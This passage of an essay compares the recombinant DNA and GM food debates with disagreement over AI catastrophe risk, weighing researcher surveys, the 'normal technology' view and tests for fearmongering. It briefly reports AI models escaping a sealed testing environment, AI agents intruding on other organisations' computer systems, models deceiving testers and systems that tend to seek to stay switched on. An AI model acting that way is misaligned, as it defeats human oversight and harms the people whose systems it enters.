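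By then the argument had spread beyond the scientists. When Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and on its advice the city wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Berg, who had drafted the letter that started the argument, travelled the country arguing against such laws.

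### What changed biologists' minds

The fear faded largely because nothing went wrong. In February 1978 Berg wrote in a draft revision of his letter that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published the revision because Congress was already losing interest.

That record was only limited evidence of safety. If every study had the same chance *p* of causing visible harm, the chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies would be (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is below 5 percent when *p* is above about 1.2 percent. The record therefore made a rate of one harmful study in 50 very unlikely, but a rate of one in 1,000 remained quite possible, and that would be far too high for a bacterium that spreads cancer. Many of the studies also took place under the new precautions, so they were little evidence of what would have happened without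 them.

Biologists also had theoretical reasons to worry less. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that bacteria burdened with foreign genes would compete badly with ordinary ones and die out. Grace points out that scientists already knew laboratory mutants tended to be weak. They later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature. These arguments explained why the accidents had not happened, which a count of harmless experiments could not do.

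The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for experiments with *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and a year later it made the guidelines voluntary.

Several prominent scientists thought the alarm had been a mistake. Watson called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter, and by 1977 he was describing the moratorium as "a silly emotional response". Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, had worried that the debate would disturb the public needlessly and lead to restrictions on all research. Others thought Berg was too permissive. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, doubted that anyone should do the work at all, and the Nobel laureate George Wald opposed it in a public debate in Cambridge.

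Berg and his colleagues had never claimed that the danger was real. They had asked people to put some experiments on hold because, as Berg later told Discover magazine, "we didn't really know if there is any danger". A seven-month delay was a small loss in exchange for time to think. Watson's complaint is more persuasive when applied to the years of rules and hearings that followed, which Berg had not foreseen.

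Charlie Harrison compared worried AI researchers to the atomic scientists, who knew their technology well and were right to fear it. The molecular biologists of 1974 also knew theirs well, but the harm they feared never happened. An estimate of how often insiders raise false alarms should include both groups.

### How closely 1970s genetics resembles AI

When Europeans argued about GM crops in the 1990s, the products were already on sale and scientific bodies were mostly answering campaigners. The 1974 debate over recombinant DNA was much more like today's debate over AI. Leading researchers issued the warning, equally eminent colleagues thought they were overreacting, and hardly anyone had data. Judging the risk also required knowledge of infectious disease, which most of them had not studied, much as AI researchers have to make forecasts outside their own field. The historian Luis Campos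 sees parallels between the two controversies, and recalls a time when "highly trained folks were landing in different places".

In 2015 Grace, who later led the survey of thousands of AI researchers, judged that fears about recombinant DNA had had more support from leading practitioners than fears about AI did. AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk at the time. The two cases have become more alike since Hinton and Bengio began warning the public in 2023.

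Containment is the biggest difference. A biologist could put a dangerous organism behind an airlock, weaken it, and measure how many bacteria survived. AI companies sell their models to millions of people, and two OpenAI models reportedly escaped even a sealed-off testing environment. Nobody has built a superintelligent system yet, so researchers also can't run 250 trials of one.

Berg was also dealing with a small community. Many people who wanted to use the technique had to ask him for materials, and the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. No single body funds AI research in the United States, let alone in China.

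The biologists also had less money at stake, though they had some commercial interests. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) records that the new techniques had "as yet" no practical application. But the Stanford student Peter Lobban had proposed making human hormones in bacteria in 1969, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) reports that company representatives attended Asilomar. In 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines during the race to clone the insulin gene.

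Hurlbut (2025) observes in *Taking responsibility* that people still hold up Asilomar as a model for how scientists can govern themselves. However, the moratorium succeeded among academics who shared a funder and had few products to sell, and the rules came under strain once there was a race to make a valuable drug. Its success is therefore a poor reason to expect that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars committed to AI could keep to a voluntary pause.

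### What the consensus on GM crops covers

The consensus on GM food needed its own evidence, most of which came after the first crops went on sale. The NIH's decision to relax its rules for laboratory bacteria did not settle whether GM maize was safe to eat, because scientists had made those bacteria unfit to live outside the lab, while companies wanted their crops to thrive in fields and be eaten.

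Matan Shelomi, an entomologist at National Taiwan University, defends this consensus and states it carefully. According to Shelomi (2026), in *The Definition of Scientific Consensus and the Shifting Debate on GMO Safety*, genetic modification is not in itself a risk to people, and each GM strain on the market is no riskier than the same strain without the modification. A new GM food could still be harmful. Researchers once put a gene from Brazil nuts into soybeans, tested the result, and found that it triggered reactions in people with Brazil nut allergies. The soybeans never went on sale. Plant scientist Kevin Folta cites a survey in which 88 percent of AAAS scientists called GM food safe, in Folta (2015), in *We Declare No Consensus!*

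Scientists agree much less about what happens on the farm. Ronald and Haro von Mogel (2013), two supporters of the technology, published 20 points on which they believed scientists had reached a consensus. They included one drawback, that weeds evolve resistance where farmers rely on a single herbicide. Staff of the Union of Concerned Scientists supported some of the points but rejected or ignored others.

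In 2015 Philip Landrigan and Charles Benbrook argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that GM crops had become a matter of public health, partly because companies had mainly engineered them to survive weedkillers. *Anti-GMO in the NEJM* (2015), a post from The NESS, a sceptics' society, replied that they had confused genetic modification with herbicide use. The two are separable, since Hawaiian farmers grow a GM papaya that was engineered to resist a virus, not weedkiller. But a farmer who buys herbicide-resistant soybeans almost certainly intends to spray them, so an assessment of that crop is incomplete if it leaves out the spraying.

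The effect of GM crops on wildlife depends on the crop and on what farmers did before. Montenegro (2009), in *Scientific Flip-Flop*, collected the views of five writers and researchers, who each chose a different example. Pamela Ronald, a plant geneticist, pointed to northern China, where farmers who adopted insect-resistant cotton cut their yearly insecticide use by 156 million pounds within four years. Raj Patel, a writer and activist, said GM crops had done worse in most respects in the British government's field trials. In those trials, researchers compared weeds and insects in fields of herbicide-resistant and conventional crops, and found less wildlife with GM beet and oilseed rape but more with GM maize.

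The same writers disagreed about yields. Nina Fedoroff, then science adviser to the US Secretary of State, credited genetic modification with most of the recent increases in crop yields. An international assessment involving about 400 scientists had reported gains of 10 to 33 percent in some places and losses in others. In 2016 the National Academies committee found that GM crops had not discernibly raised yields, as the Center for Genetics and Society notes, which counts against Fedoroff's claim.

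Questions of ownership mostly fall outside biology. Doezema reports that less than 2 percent of landowners in Paraguay own 80 percent of the farmland, most of which grows soybeans that Monsanto engineered. Regulators also seldom ask whether such a distribution is fair. When US officials invited comments on the environmental effects of a GM salmon, they received about 38,000 and dismissed all but about 90 as irrelevant to their analysis.

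### Two challenges to the consensus

The best-known scientific dissent is *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015). Angelika Hilbeck is an ecologist in Zurich, and her 14 co-authors include the activist Vandana Shiva and Brian Wynne, the sociologist who interviewed the Cumbrian sheep farmers. More than 300 people had signed the statement by December 2013. They argued that the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to show whether GM crops are safe or harmful.

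Some of their criticisms are good. Nobody had tracked the health of people who ate GM food, and doing so would have been difficult in North America, where the food carried no labels. They also examined the European Commission's volume of research, which supporters often cite as proof of safety. Its food safety section refers to only five published animal-feeding studies, none of which tested a GM food on sale or lasted longer than 90 days.

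Hilbeck and colleagues also emphasize that more than 160 countries have agreed to assess GM foods case by case. This is a good objection to the claim that all GM foods are safe, but it hardly affects the narrower consensus, because regulators assessed the foods now on sale individually before approving them.

They are most convincing about the environment, where they cite a survey of 62 life scientists. Those trained in molecular biology or funded by industry mostly viewed GM crops positively, while ecologists and independent, publicly funded scientists were more likely to be moderately negative. The sample is small, but it suggests that molecular biologists and ecologists may mean different things by a crop's risks.

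Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who had written a history of the recombinant DNA controversy, said in *Questioning GMOs* (2014) that "the scientific debate is not resolved" and that other scientists had marginalised the dissenters. In his 2015 review, *An Illusory Consensus behind GMO Health Assessment*, he compared eight earlier reviews of the research and found that they reached different conclusions, according to a sympathetic summary by the Bioscience Resource Project. He also identified 26 studies that reported "adverse effects or uncertainties" in animals that ate GM feed, as quoted by Food Tank. Some of those studies may have reported uncertainties without finding harm.

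### How defenders of the consensus replied

Shelomi unfairly dismisses Hilbeck's signatories as people from fields "wholly unrelated to biology or health". The organisers invited scientists and physicians as well as social scientists and lawyers, and asked for a doctorate or a law degree. But a doctorate in sociology does not qualify anyone to assess a feeding trial, and it is impossible to tell from the total of 300 how many toxicologists agreed. Hilbeck also chaired ENSSER, the European network that organised the statement. In its announcement, *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (2015), she said the signatories had peer-reviewed the text, although signing a statement is much easier than reviewing one.

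Shelomi does not apply his own standard consistently. He writes that a physicist's opinion on GM safety is as irrelevant as a mechanic's, yet he counts the Nobel laureates' letter as evidence of the consensus, and many of those laureates were physicists. A similar objection applies to the 88 percent in Folta's survey, because AAAS members work in every branch of science.

The criticism of the studies themselves is much stronger. In *Published GMO studies find no evidence of harm when corrected for multiple comparisons* (2016), Panchin and Tuzhikov reanalysed data from several widely debated papers. The original researchers had not allowed for the number of comparisons they made, and once this was corrected, the evidence of harm was often too weak to distinguish from chance. Scientists commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5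 percent of the time. A researcher who compares two groups of healthy rats on 20 independent measures therefore has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Sanchez and Parrott (2017), in *Studies claiming serious GMO crop risks published mostly in low quality journals*, examined 35 papers that critics often cite as evidence of harm and judged them to be weak. Sanchez directs ChileBio, which represents biotechnology companies, so readers may want an independent assessment of the papers. Sanchez and Parrott calculated that the 35 papers made up fewer than 5 percent of all studies on the safety of GM food and feed. If every study had tested a harmless food for a single effect, chance alone would have produced about that many alarming results.

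Shelomi's comparison of Krimsky's 26 studies with an earlier review of 1,783 publications is less helpful. Krimsky was collecting papers that reported problems, while the larger review also covered environmental research, which can't show whether food is safe to eat. Counting papers also has limits, because one sound experiment showing harm, repeated by other laboratories, would matter more than hundreds of weak ones that found nothing. Volunteers for the Cornell Alliance for Science, a group that promotes biotechnology, set out to measure the consensus by rating more than 12,000 abstracts. In *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety*, Antoniou and Robinson (2017) rightly objected that nobody can judge a study from its abstract alone.

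No such result has appeared for a GM food on sale. Critics answer that independent researchers have struggled to look for one. In 2009, more than 20 US scientists complained to the Environmental Protection Agency that seed companies' legal terms prevented truly independent research on many critical questions. They withheld their names for fear of losing access to the seeds. Their complaint is a good reason to allow more independent research and to be a little less confident in the consensus than Shelomi is, but it is not evidence that the food is harmful.

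### Which claim scientists endorsed

It is fair to say that scientists endorsed approved GM foods as no less safe to eat than their conventional equivalents. The main scientific bodies say so, most of the research supports this, and the dissenters have mainly shown that some supporters exaggerate. Scientists gave no comparable endorsement to GM farming as a whole, and found that its effects on wildlife, yields and herbicide use varied from crop to crop.

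The history also makes the reversal less complete, because molecular biologists warned about genetic engineering before GM crops existed or Greenpeace opposed them. Most of these biologists became less worried as evidence accumulated. AI researchers may eventually become less worried too, but Berg's colleagues had experiments that had caused no harm and a theory of why the bacteria would die out. Nobody yet has equivalent evidence or theory for superintelligence.

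## What AI researchers believe about catastrophe

AI research is a large field, and most of the people in it have never signed a letter or resigned in protest. Surveys are the best guide to what they think, but two large ones seem to contradict each other. In a 2023 survey, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI, or something comparably bad, at 5 percent or more. In a 2024 survey, only 3.4 percent of the researchers who said what worried them most about AI named existential risk.

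Each side can cite one of the results. Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Karanam, a member of the team behind the later survey, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

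### Two surveys and two questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the 2023 survey and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the other survey.

| | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
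| Who received invitations | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | Authors of AI-related papers, including people who apply AI in other fields |
| Invitations | 18,459 delivered | 99,516 sent |
| Responses | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 in the analysis (4.3%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question about catastrophe | The chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
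| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 3.4% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6 percent response rate, but that figure includes people who started the survey and didn't finish it.

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its question. The most common version, which 1,321 people answered, asked for the chance of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", with no time limit. The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

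The project repeated the survey in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In this survey, which Alexander cited, over half gave a chance of at least 10 percent. Opinion may hardly have changed since 2023, when one version of the question had already produced 51 percent. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority was also nearly the same, at 72 percent compared with 70 in 2023.

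### How both results can be true

A researcher can take extinction seriously without worrying about it most. Suppose that 100 researchers answer both surveys, with these invented results:

| Researchers | Chance they give to an extinction-level outcome | Their main worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |
| 22 | 10% | Criminals using AI |
| 30 | 5% | Misinformation |
| 45 | 1% | Lost jobs or hype |

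Fifty-five of the 100 researchers put the chance at 5 percent or more, and the median is 5 percent, yet only three name extinction as their main worry. The 22 in the second row may think criminals are certain to use AI and already do. A researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about a likelier harm.

The real surveys fit this pattern. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of researchers said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Misinformation also ranked near the top in the London survey, at 8.8 percent, behind malicious use at 10.6 percent and misuse at 9.9 percent. No worry drew much more than a tenth of the answers, so researchers were less dismissive than the 3.4 percent figure suggests.

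The invented example doesn't explain everything. About one in ten of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 25 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and it would be odd for many of them to name something else as their main worry. The way the London team sorted the answers is probably part of the explanation. The team read 3,718 answers and created 51 categories, with existential risk separate from "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent). Together these five categories cover at most 12 percent of the answers, and perhaps less because one answer could go into as many as three categories.

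At 12 percent, this combined worry would rank ahead of malicious use. But anyone who combines those categories should also combine malicious use with misuse, for a total of up to 20 percent. Either way, most researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping human control. Karanam's answer still goes too far, because the survey measured only whether extinction was researchers' greatest concern, not whether they were concerned about it.

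### The dispute over wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of the AI Impacts survey's questions were written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts itself focuses on existential risk. Dietterich's complaint fits at least one question, which required respondents to assume, even if they doubted it, that somebody would eventually build machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

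Grace replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says half of the respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Her team also tested the questions on researchers, who explained aloud what they thought each one meant. As for pleasing funders, she says money for this work is easy to find, and much of it went to paying respondents.

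Her own data show that wording matters. The second version of the extinction question covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Losing control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so the chance of this can't logically be higher than the chance from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the narrower question and 5 percent for the general one, and the means were 19.4 and 16.2 percent.

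The difference between the two means is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about 2.7 times its standard error, the typical size of the difference that random allocation alone would create. Respondents also gave higher answers to the narrower question in 2022. Psychologists have found the same mistake in other settings, where people judge an event more likely once somebody describes how it might happen.

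Forecasts of timing were even less consistent, differing by 69 years for two nearly identical events. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do the same for every *occupation* only by 2116.

Critics also ask whether people who say "5 percent" mean something far smaller. In a separate experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues told some college graduates the odds of rare events, such as a fatal lightning strike (1 in 300,000), before asking them to express the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

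Grace doubts that this happened in her survey. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001 percent would have typed 0 or 1, and that people who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her first argument is persuasive, but the second is weaker, since some people think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them.

The London survey's open question avoids numbers, but it presupposes that respondents are worried and lets each name only one worry. The answers therefore can't distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible from one who ranks it a close second. Neither survey gives a probability reliable enough to use in a calculation. The AI Impacts survey can still show that many researchers don't consider the danger negligible, and Grace claims little more than that. She says people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried about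 extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to prove them wrong.

### Who answers

About 85 percent of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

On the question that nearly everyone answered, 38 percent of 2,704 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. That is about 1,000 published AI researchers, even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger absurd. It is much less certain that at least half the field gives such outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Some 58 percent of respondents did, but the figure for everyone invited would be below half if fewer than about 49 percent of those who didn't respond would have said the same.

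Grace has good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or not at all about these effects gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment, 5 percent.

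None of this shows what the 85 percent who didn't respond think, and their absence could bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace found that women were less likely than men to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

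Grace thinks the London survey is weaker on this point, because a smaller share of people responded and the team didn't report trying to measure the bias. O'Donovan and colleagues admit that the people who wanted to answer their questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. But their larger and more varied sample is more useful for some purposes. Someone who uses machine learning to study proteins may know less than a conference author about the newest chatbots, but more about what AI does in ordinary use.

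### Smaller groups of experts

Surveys of people who gathered because of the danger clearly show the effect of self-selection. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, all connected with the Summit on Existential Security, agreed to publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent, and none was below 5 percent. These people chose to work on the problem, so it would be surprising if they thought it small. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to hear about the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent before anyone had spoken. The question was slightly reworded from the AI Impacts survey, in which the researchers' median was 5 percent.

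Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should start with the basic concepts. That may be right, but concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

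*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts took part in late 2025. Delphi studies ask experts for their judgments in several rounds and show them the group's answers between rounds so that they can reconsider. The paper counts a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. A single hurricane can do that much damage, so an expert could expect a catastrophe in this sense and still think extinction almost impossible. Any comparison with the results of AI Impacts should explain this difference.

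The experts in the Delphi study also chose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. If they had picked at random, about 12.5 percent of them would have chosen each item. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5 percent. As in the London survey, no single concern dominated.

Researchers at the leading companies may hold different views from the field as a whole. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive progress.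 Seventeen expected the most capable research systems to stay inside companies or governments, out of public view.

This helps explain why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* sound more alarmed than the average respondent in the London survey, where 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The employees may know something that academics don't, or they may have absorbed the beliefs of the companies that hired them. It isn't possible to tell which from 25 interviews.

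### AI as a "normal technology"

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the picture of it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. The phrase does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

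Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI is likely to take decades to transform the economy, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but other people then have to build useful products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before those products make much difference. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

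These researchers also distinguish between intelligence and power. They argue that a very capable system can't do much damage unless people give it the means, and they expect companies to try it on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would then fail long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They therefore consider the danger of AI pursuing catastrophic goals of its own speculative.

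They think criminal misuse is a more ordinary problem, but they don't expect AI models to prevent it by refusing requests. A model that writes a marketing email usually can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster, whereas an email filter can check the sender and the links. They therefore want governments to strengthen such defences and make society more resilient. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and make everyone more vulnerable if those few failed. They also think estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, so the AI Impacts median would not worry them much.

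The surveys partly support this view. The common worries about misuse and misinformation fit it well. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts asked its respondents how likely advanced AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043, and the median answer was below an even chance for only one, taking action to gain power.

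But a person can worry about misinformation and still expect superintelligence. About half of the researchers in the London survey thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, a much quicker change than the spread of electricity.

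The weakest point in the "normal technology" view is probably its assumption that companies will wait until a system has proved reliable before giving it much freedom. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems during 2026. Evidently all three had given their agents more freedom than they could safely use. A defender of the view could reply that careless companies and faulty software are normal, and that none of these incidents became a catastrophe.

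### Experts and the public in both debates

AI experts are much more positive than the public about AI, as scientists were about GM food, so the AI debate does not completely reverse the GM debate.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat (Pew Research Center, published 2015) | 88% of AAAS scientists | 37% of US adults |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (Pew, published 2025) | 56% of AI experts | 17% of US adults |
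| The benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 87% of AI researchers | 57% of the British public |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Under 1% of AI researchers | 36% of the British public |

The difference over GM food was 51 points, the widest on any issue in Pew's survey. For AI, Pew found a difference of 39 points. The British comparison is looser, because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public answered a separate survey a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers based in Britain did not hold markedly different views on the main issues.

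About 55 percent of the experts in the AI Impacts survey said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Plant scientists have often said the same about fears of GM food.

Still, the AI questions in the table cover its overall effects, whereas the GM food question was about safety. Researchers can expect AI to do more good than harm and also see a real chance of disaster. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought machines that outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

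Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard found a similar mixture in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The largest group of scientists, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4 percent of the public. Ten percent of scientists and 25 percent of the public were sceptical.

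AI researchers' mixture of hope and fear is where AI differs most from GM food. Nearly nine in ten AAAS scientists called GM food safe, while between 38 and 51 percent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The reversal therefore holds for a prominent and sizeable group of AI researchers, but not for the profession as a whole, which is far more enthusiastic about AI than the public is.

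### Answers from before the events of 2026

Almost all of these answers are old by the standards of the field. The main AI Impacts results date from 2023, and the London survey, the later AI Impacts survey and Pew's survey of AI experts are from 2024. The interviews and the Delphi study followed in 2025, and the safety leaders gave their estimates in February 2026. When they answered, none of the respondents had seen the intrusions by AI agents, read *Pacing the Frontier* or heard of Jacob Coxon.

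Alexander thinks current estimates of the risk would probably be higher. Some researchers have become more worried. Paul Christiano, who had earlier estimated a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

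Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Hinton and Bengio signed public warnings. The survey results are a reason for caution about assuming that the rest of the field became more alarmed too. Researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 percent. On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, their mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent.

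Surveys suggest that AI researchers have changed their minds about the pace of AI development. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, 38 percent preferred faster progress, and the rest were content with the current speed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions were different, and the earlier one didn't offer the option of stopping, so the size of the change is uncertain.

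If the new figure is right, researchers have moved closer to the public on this question. Hendrix collected five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

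## When a warning counts as fearmongering

Many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, but sincere experts can still frighten people more than the evidence justifies. Critics accused Evan Hubinger of doing so in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In both debates, critics who make this charge seldom say what evidence would confirm or refute it.

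In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) answered Hubinger by confessing to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends walked into a lab full of students writing term papers and falsely announced that a computer virus was spreading. The students screamed, yanked out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not stop the panic they had started.

The prank was fearmongering by any standard, because Cantrill knew there was no virus. Hubinger seems to believe what he wrote, so a fair test for fearmongering has to consider more than whether the writer is lying.

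### Five questions to ask about a warning

1. Does the evidence support the claim?
2. Does the speaker say how uncertain it is?
3. Does the speaker believe it?
4. Is the alarm in proportion to the probability of the harm multiplied by its size?
5. Does the speaker correct the claim if it turns out to be wrong?

Only the third question is about the speaker's state of mind. A company may profit from a warning, but that doesn't answer any of the other four questions, and a cynic's warning can still be true. Someone sincere can do a lot of damage by repeating an alarming claim without checking it.

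A warning that fails only the first question is a mistake. It becomes fearmongering when the speaker frightened people despite knowing the evidence was weak, or without checking it. The harm that Paul Berg's 1974 letter about recombinant DNA warned of never came, but the letter was not fearmongering, because he said that the risk was only potential and later drafted a revision when the experiments proved harmless.

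The fourth question needs some arithmetic. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the harmful event, the exposure is the value of what it threatens, and the vulnerability is the share of that value it would destroy. If a flood has a 1 percent chance each year, threatens houses worth £10 million and would destroy 30 percent of their value, the risk is £30,000 a year. For human extinction, the exposure is everyone alive and perhaps everyone who would have lived later. Benthall complains that those issuing the warnings are much less clear about the hazard, which they often just call "AI".

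### Safety findings and forecasts

The claim that approved GM foods are no riskier than conventional foods needs different evidence from the claim that future AI may cause a catastrophe. The first is about products people have eaten for about 30 years, while the second is a forecast about systems nobody has built.

| | The claim about approved GM foods | The forecast about future AI |
|---|---|---|
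| Available evidence | Feeding studies, chemical comparisons, disease records | Behaviour of current AI systems, trends in their abilities, theory |
| What it can establish | Any extra risk is too small for these methods to detect | Some of the steps towards a catastrophe are possible, or have already happened |
| What it cannot establish | That the next GM food will be safe | How likely the remaining steps are |
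| What would count against the claim | An experiment that shows harm and that other laboratories can repeat | A reliable way to control very capable systems, or a long halt in progress |

Shelomi argues that a scientific consensus comes from analysing data, not from polling scientists. On health questions, he wants three kinds of evidence to agree. For smoking, studies of patients showed that smokers were more likely to get lung cancer, experiments showed that distilled tobacco smoke caused tumours in animals, and pathologists worked out how smoke damages the airways. By 1954 the three kinds of evidence agreed, and medical organisations began to say so.

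Nobody can make the same kind of case for an AI catastrophe. There are no past AI catastrophes to study, and experiments on today's models may not apply to much more capable ones. Researchers have proposed ways one could happen, but they disagree about whether these would work. Even if every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, that number would still be based on their judgment rather than on measurement.

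Astronomers can agree on a claim about the future, such as the date of the next eclipse, because their theory has predicted a great many eclipses correctly. AI researchers have no theory with a comparable record, but they can still reach a consensus on smaller claims, such as whether a particular model deceived its testers.

It would be unfair to call a forecast fearmongering just because it lacks the evidence that a safety finding needs. A forecaster can still reasonably be expected to explain how the harm might happen, admit what is guesswork, and say what would change their mind.

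### Séralini's rats

On 19 September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, published the most famous study to report harm from a GM food. His team had fed rats for two years on NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup. Some rats ate the maize, some ate maize that had been sprayed with Roundup, and others drank water containing Roundup. Each treatment came in three doses, so each sex had nine treated groups, plus one control group. Each group had only ten rats, for a total of 200.

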